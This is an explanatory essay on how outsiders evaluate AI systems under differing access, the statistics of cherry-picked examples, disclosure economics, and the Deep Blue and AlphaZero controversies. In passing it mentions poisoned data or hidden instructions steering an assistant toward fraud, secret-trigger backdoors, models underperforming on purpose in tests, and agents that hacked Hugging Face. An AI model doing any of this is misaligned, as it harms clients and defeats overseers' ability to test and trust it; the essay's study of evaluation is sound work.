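# What outsiders can learn about an AI system from selected outputs, developer-built tools, APIs and open weights

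## Forms of access and the questions they are meant to answer

Most people who study an advanced AI system are outsiders who did not build it. They are academics, journalists, government testers, competitors, and sometimes evaluators hired or invited by the developer (the company or laboratory that built the system). The developer decides what they can see. It may provide a few published examples, a website for exploring stored results, paid access to the running system, a downloadable copy, or internal records and conversations with staff.

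Two careful people can study the same system and reach conclusions that seem to conflict but are both true, because they are answering different questions. Suppose a company publishes ten correct proofs by a new theorem-proving program. A mathematician who checks all ten can report that the program proves hard theorems. A colleague who runs the program on 200 fresh problems and sees it solve 12 can report that it usually fails.

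*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial advice firm whose assistant, built on another company's language model, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product over several weeks. Someone may have tampered with the training data or the database the assistant consults, or given it a hidden instruction. The firm can use its logs to trace what the assistant read and did, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can test whether tampered training data produced the behaviour. A regulator who arrives afterwards sees only the harmful outputs and has to guess at the cause, with much less confidence.

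### What there is to see

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes more from learned numbers than from hand-written rules. These numbers are called weights, or parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model does better on the training data. The gradients are the calculated size and direction of each adjustment. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, so a series of checkpoints can show when an ability or an unwanted behaviour first appeared. Anyone with the weights can run the model, inspect it and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples.

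Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes while processing a particular input. They change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. A language model's computation ends with a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling procedure then picks one, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text is output, produced token by token like the rest, though it is easy to mistake for a view of the model's internals. It may or may not match the computation that led to the answer.

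Most outsiders never work with these numbers directly. They use an API, an interface that lets their programs send inputs to a model on the developer's computers and receive outputs.

### Five forms of access

The most limited form of access is curated output, which consists of examples, transcripts or scores that the developer picked from a larger pool. An outsider can check each item, but usually doesn't know how large the pool was or how the developer chose from it. Some developers also build an analysis tool, such as a searchable archive of a program's games or a viewer for the parts of a network. Outsiders can then choose what to examine, but only from the material the developer included and labeled.

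With an API, outsiders write their own inputs and can send thousands of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum access an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. But the model that outsiders query may not be the one employees use. A forum essay from mid-2026, *Model access for third-parties*, gives five reasons: the developer may never release its best model, release it late, add refusals and filters, charge too much or ration use, or keep techniques such as fine-tuning to itself. A commenter on the essay distinguishes using a model for work from studying it, which depends much more on fine-tuning and seeing the internals.

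Open weights let outsiders study a model without relying on the developer. Anyone can download the model, run it without the developer's filters, look at its activations and keep the same version for later work. Interpreting the internals is harder than getting access to them. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) mostly covers techniques that need only inputs and outputs, partly because networks are so complicated that internal information is difficult to use.

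The remaining form is access to records or staff inside the company: training data, code, logs, internal test results, interviews. In its fullest version, the outsider becomes an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Evaluators may not be able to publish everything they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders also depend on the developer to supply the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits, based on how much each audit takes on trust. The higher levels aim to rule out deception as well as honest error.

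These forms of access do not fit neatly into a ranking in which each includes everything below it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* comes close to such a ranking by ordering access according to how near an auditor gets to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, but it also notes that auditors who can see the weights typically do not get the training data. Someone with open weights can therefore measure almost anything the model does and still not know which training documents led to that behavior.

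Investigators can also have privileged access to records and staff without being able to query the model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But they could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun an odd case with one word changed, as a hobbyist can with a downloaded model.

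### Black, grey, white and outside the box

Software testers have long distinguished black-box from white-box testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to AI. Black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal signals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to fine-tune. The paper also defines "de facto" white-box access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on the model through a controlled interface but cannot copy the weights.

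Casper and colleagues' fourth category, outside-the-box access, covers information beyond the model itself, including training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and findings from internal tests. They tabulate which techniques each kind of access permits, and no technique appears under both white-box and outside-the-box. An auditor with the full model can run test sets, search for attacks and fine-tune, but needs outside-the-box access to evaluate the training data. Outside-the-box access alone does not let an auditor run even a simple test set.

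Other writers use the same terms differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include training data in white-box access, and they define a grey-box investigator as someone who has logs and prompts but cannot see the model's internals. Two "grey-box" studies may therefore share no kind of evidence beyond inputs and outputs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends a shared vocabulary and common access tiers, which suggests that the terms have not settled. The definitions from Casper and colleagues seem the most useful because they separate the model from its documentation.

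### Separating access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is about outside tests for dangerous abilities, mainly before release. It treats model access, model information and evaluation time as separate things that a developer can grant or withhold.

One classification of model access runs from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. Its black-box category is broader than a public API and can include checkpoints, the raw chain of thought, a "helpful-only" version never trained to refuse harmful requests, and the option to turn off the safety filters. It counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or its de facto equivalent.

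Developers can disclose four kinds of information (training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures), each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators had been given much less time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got about a week or less.

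From these parts Charnock and colleagues assemble three access levels, and match each to a standard of "appropriate" access in the Code.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought and switchable filters | Topics in and excluded from the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, description of safety measures | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
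| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, token probabilities, filter responses | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning toward a custom objective, direct access to filters | Adds breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

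They suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to deploy depends on the result. The table reflects public knowledge in January 2026, when they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. AL2 includes no more information about training data than AL1 does, because no leading company appeared to have disclosed more than that.

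Bundling the three aspects into one level loses some of what was gained by separating them. For example, a company that hands over gradients for three days does not fit any level in the table. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will mix levels. They say that the aspects do not appear to substitute for one another, but also that deeper model access can partly make up for a short deadline. Both statements can hold because they apply to different tasks. If a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.3, an evaluator who can only sample needs about 100 queries to estimate that probability to within nine percentage points, while one who can see token probabilities needs only one query. But a black-box evaluator has no such shortcut for finding a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger switches on, even with the complete training dataset.

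### Five questions

The idea of fitting access to the research question goes back to Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). "Structured access" is Toby Shevlane's term for a controlled interaction that lets people use a system while preventing them from misusing or copying it. Bucknall and Trager asked what minimum access different kinds of safety research require. They sorted access into sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and a "meta" category for training data, checkpoints and other background. Then they coded 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers.

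Six of the papers relied on an API alone. Five of those evaluated what models do, and none were among the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as their users want) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining how models work inside). These counts date from April 2023 and exclude research that was never done because researchers lacked access. Seven of the interviewees, all at universities, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. Bucknall and Trager recommended dedicated research APIs offering token probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions and more background information.

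Their categories follow academic subfields. An outsider facing a particular system and a particular behaviour can ask something more direct:

1. Can the system do this at all?
2. How often does it do it?
3. How does it fail at worst?
4. By what internal process does it do it?
5. What in training caused it?

One genuine success shows that a system can do something, even if the developer picked it out of thousands of attempts. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have refused, lacked a tool it needed, or underperformed on purpose. The strength of a claim that a system *cannot* do something therefore depends on how hard testers tried to elicit the ability. Helpful-only versions and fine-tuning help by ruling out some of these other explanations for a poor result.

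To measure how often a system gives good answers, an evaluator needs to know the number of attempts, since ten good answers might come from ten attempts or from ten thousand. The evaluator also has to say which inputs the rate applies to. An API is often enough for this, if the evaluator can afford many queries and the model doesn't change during testing.

Random sampling is a poor way to assess worst-case failure. If 1,000 independent, randomly chosen inputs produce no failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate on inputs of that sort is below about 0.3%. That result gives little indication of whether someone deliberately searching for a phrasing that causes failure would find one. Gradients can guide such a search in ways that outputs alone cannot, which is part of why Casper and colleagues consider black-box audits insufficient.

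To learn how a model arrives at an answer, researchers record its activations and then change them. They might set one component to zero and see whether the answer changes, since a component can be active at the right moment without affecting the result. A chain of thought is a useful source of hypotheses for this work, and it may be the only source for outsiders who can't access the model's internals.

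How training produced a behaviour is the hardest thing for an outsider to find out. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct much of what the agents did and the reasoning the agents wrote down, but their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to include running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. It would be better still to retrain the model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour goes away.

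Without that kind of information, even a careful explanation can rest on a wrong premise. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who explained a model's behaviour on the assumption that its developer had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the model had never been trained this way.

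## How choosing examples changes what they prove

A proof shows that a program can produce one, even if the developer hand-picked it. What readers can infer about the program's success rate depends on how many attempts it made and how the developer chose among them. Simple probability shows how much these factors matter.

### One success from many attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

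With enough attempts, a developer can find a success to show even if the program nearly always fails. A program with a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^100), and about a 95% chance in 300.

Suppose a reader initially thinks a developer is equally likely to have that program or one that succeeds half the time. If the developer makes one attempt and it succeeds, the reader should be 98% confident that the developer has the better program. If the developer makes 100 attempts and publishes one success if it gets any, the same published proof should raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 61%.

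Publishing more examples doesn't help much if the pool grows too. The 1% program has about a 54% chance of producing at least ten correct proofs in 1,000 attempts, and more than a 99% chance in 2,000. (The ten games that DeepMind first released in 2017 from its chess program AlphaZero were also a selection.)

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real programs often solve some problems reliably and almost never solve others. Suppose a program always solves 1% of problems and never solves the rest. A hundred attempts at one randomly chosen problem then have a 1% chance of producing a success, while one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen problems still has a 63% chance of producing at least one. The chance of getting a success to show therefore depends on whether the developer kept retrying one problem or worked through many.

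A low success rate matters less when correct outputs are easy to recognise. If software can check proofs automatically, a program that succeeds 1% of the time will produce a correct one after 100 attempts on average, and nobody has to read the failures. In that case, peak ability is close to what a user cares about. Peak ability also matters for misuse, since an attacker can often retry until something works. But without an easy way to recognise success, the user has to sort through the other 99 outputs, and the published example doesn't show that work.

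### The best of k

Many outputs are better or worse rather than right or wrong. Let F(x) be the chance that one output scores x or less on some measure of quality. The best of k outputs scores x or less only if all k do, which happens with probability F(x)^k. This is the earlier calculation with success defined as scoring above x.

If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), only 2.3% of outputs score more than two standard deviations above the mean, but the best of 100 outputs does so 90% of the time. The table shows the expected best score for three pool sizes, first in standard deviations and then for a system with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The last column works backwards from a published best score of 80.

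| Pool size (k) | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best if the mean is 50 | Approximate mean if the best scored 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 65 | 65 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 82 | 48 |

A reader who knows k and the spread can subtract the effect of selection. Even a rough estimate of k helps, because the expected best score rises slowly as k grows. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts adds only about seven points here. But a reader who doesn't know whether the pool held 10 outputs or 1,000 can't tell whether the typical output scores 65 or 48.

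Comparing systems by their best outputs can put the system with the lower average score first. If two systems' scores both have a standard deviation of 10, the expected best of 1,000 outputs from a system with a mean of 50 is 82, while the expected best of ten from a system with a mean of 60 is only 75. Selection also favours less consistent systems. With 100 attempts each, a system with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 will usually have a higher best score (about 100) than one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 (about 85). A company that privately tests several versions of a model and puts only the top scorer on a public leaderboard is also reporting the best of several results, even if the versions' scores differ only by luck.

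The correction depends heavily on the shape of the distribution, especially at the top. If scores follow an exponential distribution, in which very high values are much more common than under the bell curve, the expected best of 100 is 4.2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.5. Outsiders who have seen only the best outputs have little evidence about which shape is right.

### What a random sample adds

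Now suppose the developer picks ten outputs at random, without looking at them first, and all ten are good. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* addresses the same problem for side effects in small medical trials and gives the exact answer as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

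If ten outputs are chosen at random and all are good, the exact 95% upper bound on the system's rate of bad outputs is 26%, which supports the claim that at least 74% of its outputs are good. If someone instead picked the ten good outputs by hand from a pool of unknown size, they show only that the rate of good outputs is above zero. A shortcut for the upper bound is to divide 3 by the sample size. This gives 30% for ten outputs, but for 300 outputs both methods give about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut for samples larger than 30.

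The 3/n figure is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the actual rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials, which makes some of them look more common than they are. Whether a study finds any side effects also depends on its detection methods, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough those methods were. For an AI system, "no failures in 300 conversations" means little if the grader would have missed most failures.

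Developers can also select among whole batches of tests. If a program fails on 3% of inputs, a batch of 100 random tests has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. A developer who runs 20 batches has about a 62% chance of getting at least one clean batch, and can then truthfully report zero failures in 100 random tests. That result gives a valid upper bound on the failure rate only if the developer would have published the batch whatever the result.

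### Why a developer might publish everything

Outsiders might be able to solve this problem by assuming the worst about anything a developer withholds, which gives the developer a reason to disclose everything. Two economists worked out this argument in 1981.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of closed boxes of apples who can't lie about the number of apples in a box but can be vague. If the seller says a box holds at least six, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

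The same reasoning applies to a developer that has measured its program's success rate. Suppose the rate is 20%, 40% or 90%, and outsiders think these are equally likely. The developer wants outsiders to think the rate is as high as possible. It can publish a complete test log, which it can't fake, or stay silent.

If every developer stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average rate, 50%. A developer with the 90% program does better by publishing. Once outsiders expect this, they infer from silence that the rate is 20% or 40% and assume 30%, so a developer with the 40% program publishes too. Only a developer with the 20% program still stays silent, so outsiders can infer that program's rate as well. Economists call this process unravelling.

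Grossman chose a difficult case, a single seller with no competitors and no repeat customers. Even there, a rule against lying is enough, so a rule that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing. If AI developers were in the same position, outsiders would hardly need to demand test logs.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The proof assumes that buyers can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." An outsider looking at ten published outputs usually can't check such a claim. Milgrom suggests studying the case where buyers can't verify how much data the salesman has, but doesn't solve it.

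Milgrom solves a version in which the buyer has time for only a few items. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every hidden item is no better than the worst one shown. The buyer isn't fooled because he knows how many items the salesman holds. By the same reasoning, a developer could publish its ten best outputs out of 1,000 without misleading a careful reader, as long as it said there were 1,000.

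### Why developers can stay silent

Publishing usually has drawbacks. An independent check of a test log takes money and staff time, and the log may help competitors copy a method. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, present a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost.

Suppose publishing the log hurts the developer as much as a 25-point drop in its perceived success rate. A developer with the 90% program still publishes, because the remaining 65 points are more than it would get by staying silent. A developer with the 40% program would be left with only 15 points, less than the 20 it would get from silence even if outsiders assumed the worst. It therefore stays silent, as does the developer with the 20% program, and outsiders estimate a 30% success rate for both. That estimate is too low for the 40% program and too high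 for the 20% program, and outsiders can't tell which is which.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, Verrecchia's condition implies that developers publish only when their rate is more than twice the disclosure cost. With a cost of 10 points, they publish only rates above 20%, and with a cost of 25 points, only rates above 50%. Verrecchia later found, as Richardson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure*, that more precise information lowers the threshold because withholding it does the firm more harm.

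Fixed costs are a simplification because, as Smith points out, much depends on how competitors react to the news. If news of a breakthrough discourages them, that alone makes it worth publishing, but news of a large untapped market may attract them. An AI company that announces a cheap training method could impress investors but also show competitors what to look for.

Unravelling can also fail when publishing is free, if outsiders don't know whether the developer has any evidence to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offers two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not change their firm's future earnings. In the standard model that grew out of this paper, presented in Smith's slides, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

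Suppose the three programs are the same, but half of all developers never ran the test. Outsiders have no reason to think those developers' programs are worse than average, so they should expect them to score 50% on average. A developer that ran the test and got 90% still publishes the result. If the developers with 20% and 40% results stay silent, outsiders should assume that any silent developer's program would score 42%, the average across everyone who is silent. Staying silent therefore raises outsiders' estimate of the 40% program by 2 points and of the 20% program by 22 points, so both developers benefit.

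If only a fifth of developers never ran the test, the developer with the 40% result publishes after all. The one with the 20% result still hides it, and outsiders assume a result of about 33% for any developer that publishes nothing. Suspicion of silence pushes developers to publish more effectively when outsiders are more confident that the evidence exists. This is a good reason to have developers announce their tests before running them, so that outsiders can learn something from a missing result.

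Published examples raise the same difficulty, because an outsider who doesn't know how many outputs the developer chose from can't tell how many bad ones it could have shown. Still, these models probably overstate how secretive firms are. Smith cites research that found the models can't explain how often managers volunteer bad news, and suggests that managers may do so to protect their reputation or avoid lawsuits.

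### When selected examples are more informative than random ones

*Strategic Sample Selection*, by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), finds that an examiner can learn more by letting a candidate pick their favourite exam questions from a larger batch than by choosing questions at random. The exam example comes from the University of Copenhagen's summary of the research, *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*.

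The comparison is between showing a reader n random results and showing the n highest of k results, where the reader knows k. Each result is the system's true quality plus noise, whose distribution the reader also knows. The reader then makes a decision, such as whether to approve the system, that should be more favourable when true quality is higher.

Whether selected results are more informative than random ones depends on the reverse hazard rate, f/F, where f is the probability density of the noise and F is the probability that the noise is at or below a given value. If the logarithm of f/F is concave (curves downward), selected results are always at least as informative as random ones, and selecting from a larger pool makes them more informative. If the logarithm is convex and the noise has no upper limit, selection always makes the results less informative. When true quality does more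 than shift the whole distribution up or down, the general condition for selection to help is that f/F is "log-supermodular", meaning that the ratio of f/F at a higher quality to f/F at a lower quality rises with the observed result.

The 2018 draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* works out which common distributions meet these conditions. Selection helps the reader when the noise is normal or logistic and hurts when it is exponential. The Gumbel distribution lies on the boundary. Choosing the best of k shifts the noise up by log k without changing its shape, so a reader who knows k can subtract log k and is no better or worse off. Roughly, selection helps when the noise has a thinner top tail and a thicker bottom tail than the Gumbel.

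This happens because selection can make results more consistent. The best of 100 normally distributed scores has a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 1 for a single score. But with exponential noise, the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.28.

A reader can learn much more from the best of 100 outputs than from one random output. Suppose the reader has to decide whether a system's mean score is 50 or 60, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. With one random output and a cutoff of 55, the reader is wrong 31% of the time, whichever mean is correct. With the best of 100 and a cutoff of 80, the reader is wrong 13% of the time if the mean is 50 and 10% of the time if it is 60. Seeing all 100 scores would be far better still, because their average would almost always show which mean is correct.

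The selection rule matters as well as the size of the pool. A developer might show a fixed number of outputs chosen at random from those that score above 70, instead of its best outputs. The 2018 draft finds that this kind of selection makes the examples less informative when noise is normally distributed, even if the reader knows the cutoff. Every example scores above 70 whether the system is good or bad, so the examples differ less between systems. The developer could restore much of the lost information by also reporting what share of outputs scored above 70.

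Uncertainty about k reduces the value of selected results. But Di Tillio and colleagues find that a reader who knows only that k is equally likely to be one or two can still do better than with random data, unless the reader was strongly inclined to approve from the start. They also find that a reader who doesn't suspect selection loses nothing if the noise is symmetric, the pool holds two results, and the reader was initially undecided, because the extra wrong approvals exactly balance the wrong rejections avoided. This result doesn't hold for large pools. In the example above, an unsuspecting reader who applies the cutoff of 55 to the best of 100 will approve the weaker system almost every time.

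Allowing selection can also help the evaluator. In an example from Di Tillio and colleagues, a researcher won't pay to collect data if the evaluator insists on seeing all of it, because showing everything wouldn't improve the average chance of approval. Letting the researcher collect two results and show the better one makes collection worthwhile, and the evaluator learns more than it would from no data. Similarly, a developer might publish no outputs if it had to publish all of them.

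These results apply to graded scores, but much of the evidence about AI systems is pass or fail. Di Tillio and colleagues note that noise with only two possible values violates their assumptions. If a developer shows ten correct proofs from 1,000 attempts, the program's success rate could be 5% or 50%, since either would almost certainly produce at least ten. The reader also needs to know how many attempts succeeded in total.

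## Chess programs judged from a few games: Deep Blue and AlphaZero

A published chess game is a complete record of the moves, which anyone can replay and check with another program. But it doesn't show how the program found them or how it plays in unpublished games. Outsiders argued about both questions for Deep Blue in 1997 and for AlphaZero twenty years later.

### Deep Blue's six games

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws. The final score was 3½ to 2½, since a draw gives each side half a point. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), outsiders knew only two things about the new version of Deep Blue before the match: IBM had remade its chess chip, and it had hired the grandmaster Joel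 Benjamin to test the program and improve its chess knowledge.

Six games are weak evidence about which side is stronger. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. IBM's team also altered the program between games, as *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, notes, so the games didn't test one fixed program. Schaeffer and Plaat congratulated the team but didn't conclude that Deep Blue was better than the best humans. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances.

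Near the end of the first game, in a lost position, Deep Blue made a rook move with no obvious purpose. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, Kasparov studied the move with his own chess computer and decided that Deep Blue was trying to lure him into a long losing sequence. He concluded from this one move, an apparent blunder, that the machine could calculate very far ahead.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so it picked one at random, according to a 2012 news item on MacSurfer. The chess programmer Robert Hyatt was sceptical, asking in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* who would program a chess engine to do that. Campbell's account probably deserves the most weight because he worked on the machine, but he gave it about 15 years after the match.

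The bigger dispute was about the second game. Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and instead made a quiet bishop move that stopped Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov resigned a few moves later, and other players then discovered that he could have forced a draw. Kasparov couldn't understand how a machine could find a move that he thought only the world's top players would find, and then miss an "easy" draw. He suggested that a human might have helped.

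Schaeffer and Plaat explained both moves by how far ahead Deep Blue could search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three. Its first choice was a queen move that won material, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get too much in return. All of this was within Deep Blue's search depth, but the draw was slightly beyond it.

Later programs made the bishop move look less mysterious. Albert Silver reports in *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015) that three leading engines of the time all chose the pawn capture that began Deep Blue's disputed sequence. One also found the queen move strong if the bishop move followed it. Corbit, in *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, quotes another poster's recollection that one version of the program Crafty had preferred the pawn capture and another the queen move. These tests show that a program can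 find the idea without help, but they can't show that Deep Blue did.

Some press accounts then mixed up the two games. Finley wrote in *Wired* in 2012 that the bug produced a move many people had thought too sophisticated for a computer, and noted that accounts differed on which game the move came from. TIME suggested that a glitch might have produced the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating. If Campbell's bug occurred in the first game, it can't explain a move in the second.

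### What the logs could settle

Deep Blue's logs recorded the lines of play it examined before each move. Kasparov asked for them during the match. According to a 1997 news report, which survives in an anonymous repost called *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, IBM agreed to place a copy with a neutral party but then refused to release the logs to Kasparov or the public. About two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote that he still didn't have the complete printouts.

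Kasparov also challenged IBM to a ten-game rematch with an independent organiser. Schaeffer and Plaat recount that he wanted advance access to the logs of ten Deep Blue games against a neutral player or another computer. His representative would have been present at those games, so IBM couldn't have chosen ten good ones from a larger set. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

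IBM eventually put the logs on its website. In a comment under Albert Silver's article, Benjamin wrote that the company hadn't thought publishing them mattered much, because only conspiracy theorists cared. He asked why IBM should have to prove a negative. Another commenter quoted him as saying that the logs show each move as the program's preferred choice just before playing it. That commenter objected that IBM could have edited the logs, and that only a demonstration on the same machine with the same settings would be conclusive.

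The commenter had no evidence of editing, and inventing consistent search records for six games would have been a lot of work. Still, logs that a developer publishes later are weaker evidence than copies it hands over immediately. If a neutral party had received the logs during the match and compared them with the published version, there would be little basis for this objection.

Later analysis of the logs also revealed several big mistakes in Deep Blue's play, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the designers' technical paper, credits the victory to a combination of factors, including the chess chip, parallel computing and a complex method of evaluating positions.

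### AlphaZero's ten wins

AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself, starting with only the rules of chess. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used those estimates to explore possible continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) reported a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program that relied on handcrafted rules. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

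The preprint, a paper released before peer review, printed the moves of ten "example games" without explaining how DeepMind had chosen them. AlphaZero won all ten. The chance of drawing ten wins at random from those 100 games is the number of ways to choose ten games from the 28 wins, divided by the number of ways to choose ten from all 100:

C(28,10) / C(100,10) = 13,123,110 / 17,310,309,456,440

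This is about one in 1.3 million, so the sample clearly wasn't random.

Someone who saw only the ten games and took them for a random sample could say with 95% confidence, as with the ten good outputs in the previous section, that AlphaZero won more than 74% of its games. It actually won 28%. The Chessgames.com page for the released games, *AlphaZero* (2017), gives the "match standings" as 10–0, although the text below them gives the full result.

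The ten games also exaggerate how strong AlphaZero was. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 400-point lead therefore predicts a score of about 91%, counting a draw as half. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. (The preprint gives the formula with *e* instead of 10, which would make the lead 230 points.) A perfect score has no finite Elo equivalent. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell says that a rating can always be estimated unless one side wins every game. He adds that even a program stronger than any human won't win every game against good opponents, because a player who makes no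 mistakes will probably draw.

The ten games cover only three openings. Six are Queen's Indian Defences, two are French Defences and two are Berlin Defences. Two of the Queen's Indians reach the same position after White's 16th move because Stockfish made the same mistake in both. AlphaZero played Black in only two of the ten games, but those were two of its three wins with Black in the match.

The preprint still gave the full score. It also gave the results of another 1,200 games, 100 from each of 12 popular openings. AlphaZero won 290 of these, drew 886 and lost 24. With Black, it lost more games than it won in three of the 12 openings. Readers could see from the tables that AlphaZero sometimes lost, but they couldn't replay a loss to see what had gone wrong.

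### Complaints about the match and the selection

Some critics doubted that the match was fair. In December 2017, The Register's *Checkmate* reported the objections of Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master. He thought AlphaZero had far more powerful hardware, and he objected to the time limit of one minute per move. The article also emphasised the 5,000 specialised Google chips, called TPUs, that had generated AlphaZero's training games, though AlphaZero used four in the match.

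Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, also criticised the time limit. The grandmaster Miguel Illescas, who had been on the Deep Blue team, quotes his comments in an article on AlphaZero. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it spend longer on critical positions, and that work was useless when every move got one minute. Romstad added that this version was a year old, was running many more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested, and had too little memory for storing positions it had already analysed. He expected a higher share of draws under more normal conditions.

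Illescas added that Stockfish had no opening book, a stored collection of good early moves. He wrote that any such book would have kept it from making the mistake in the two Queen's Indian games. Those games are therefore partly evidence of how Stockfish plays without a book. Illescas still considered AlphaZero's achievement formidable.

Camacho Collados also objected to the choice of games, saying that scientific papers customarily include examples where a system does badly, so that others can understand it and build on it. The Register noted that DeepMind hadn't published AlphaZero's losses at shogi (Japanese chess) or its code. DeepMind declined to comment while the work was under peer review.

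Some chess players defended the selection, arguing that a short preprint has room for only some games and that the most instructive ones were a sensible choice for showing what was new about the program. They said that publishing all 100 games would only have led to demands for the other 1,200, and then for the 44 million training games. One commenter on Chessgames.com compared the ten selected games to a grandmaster's book of best games, in which nobody expects many losses.

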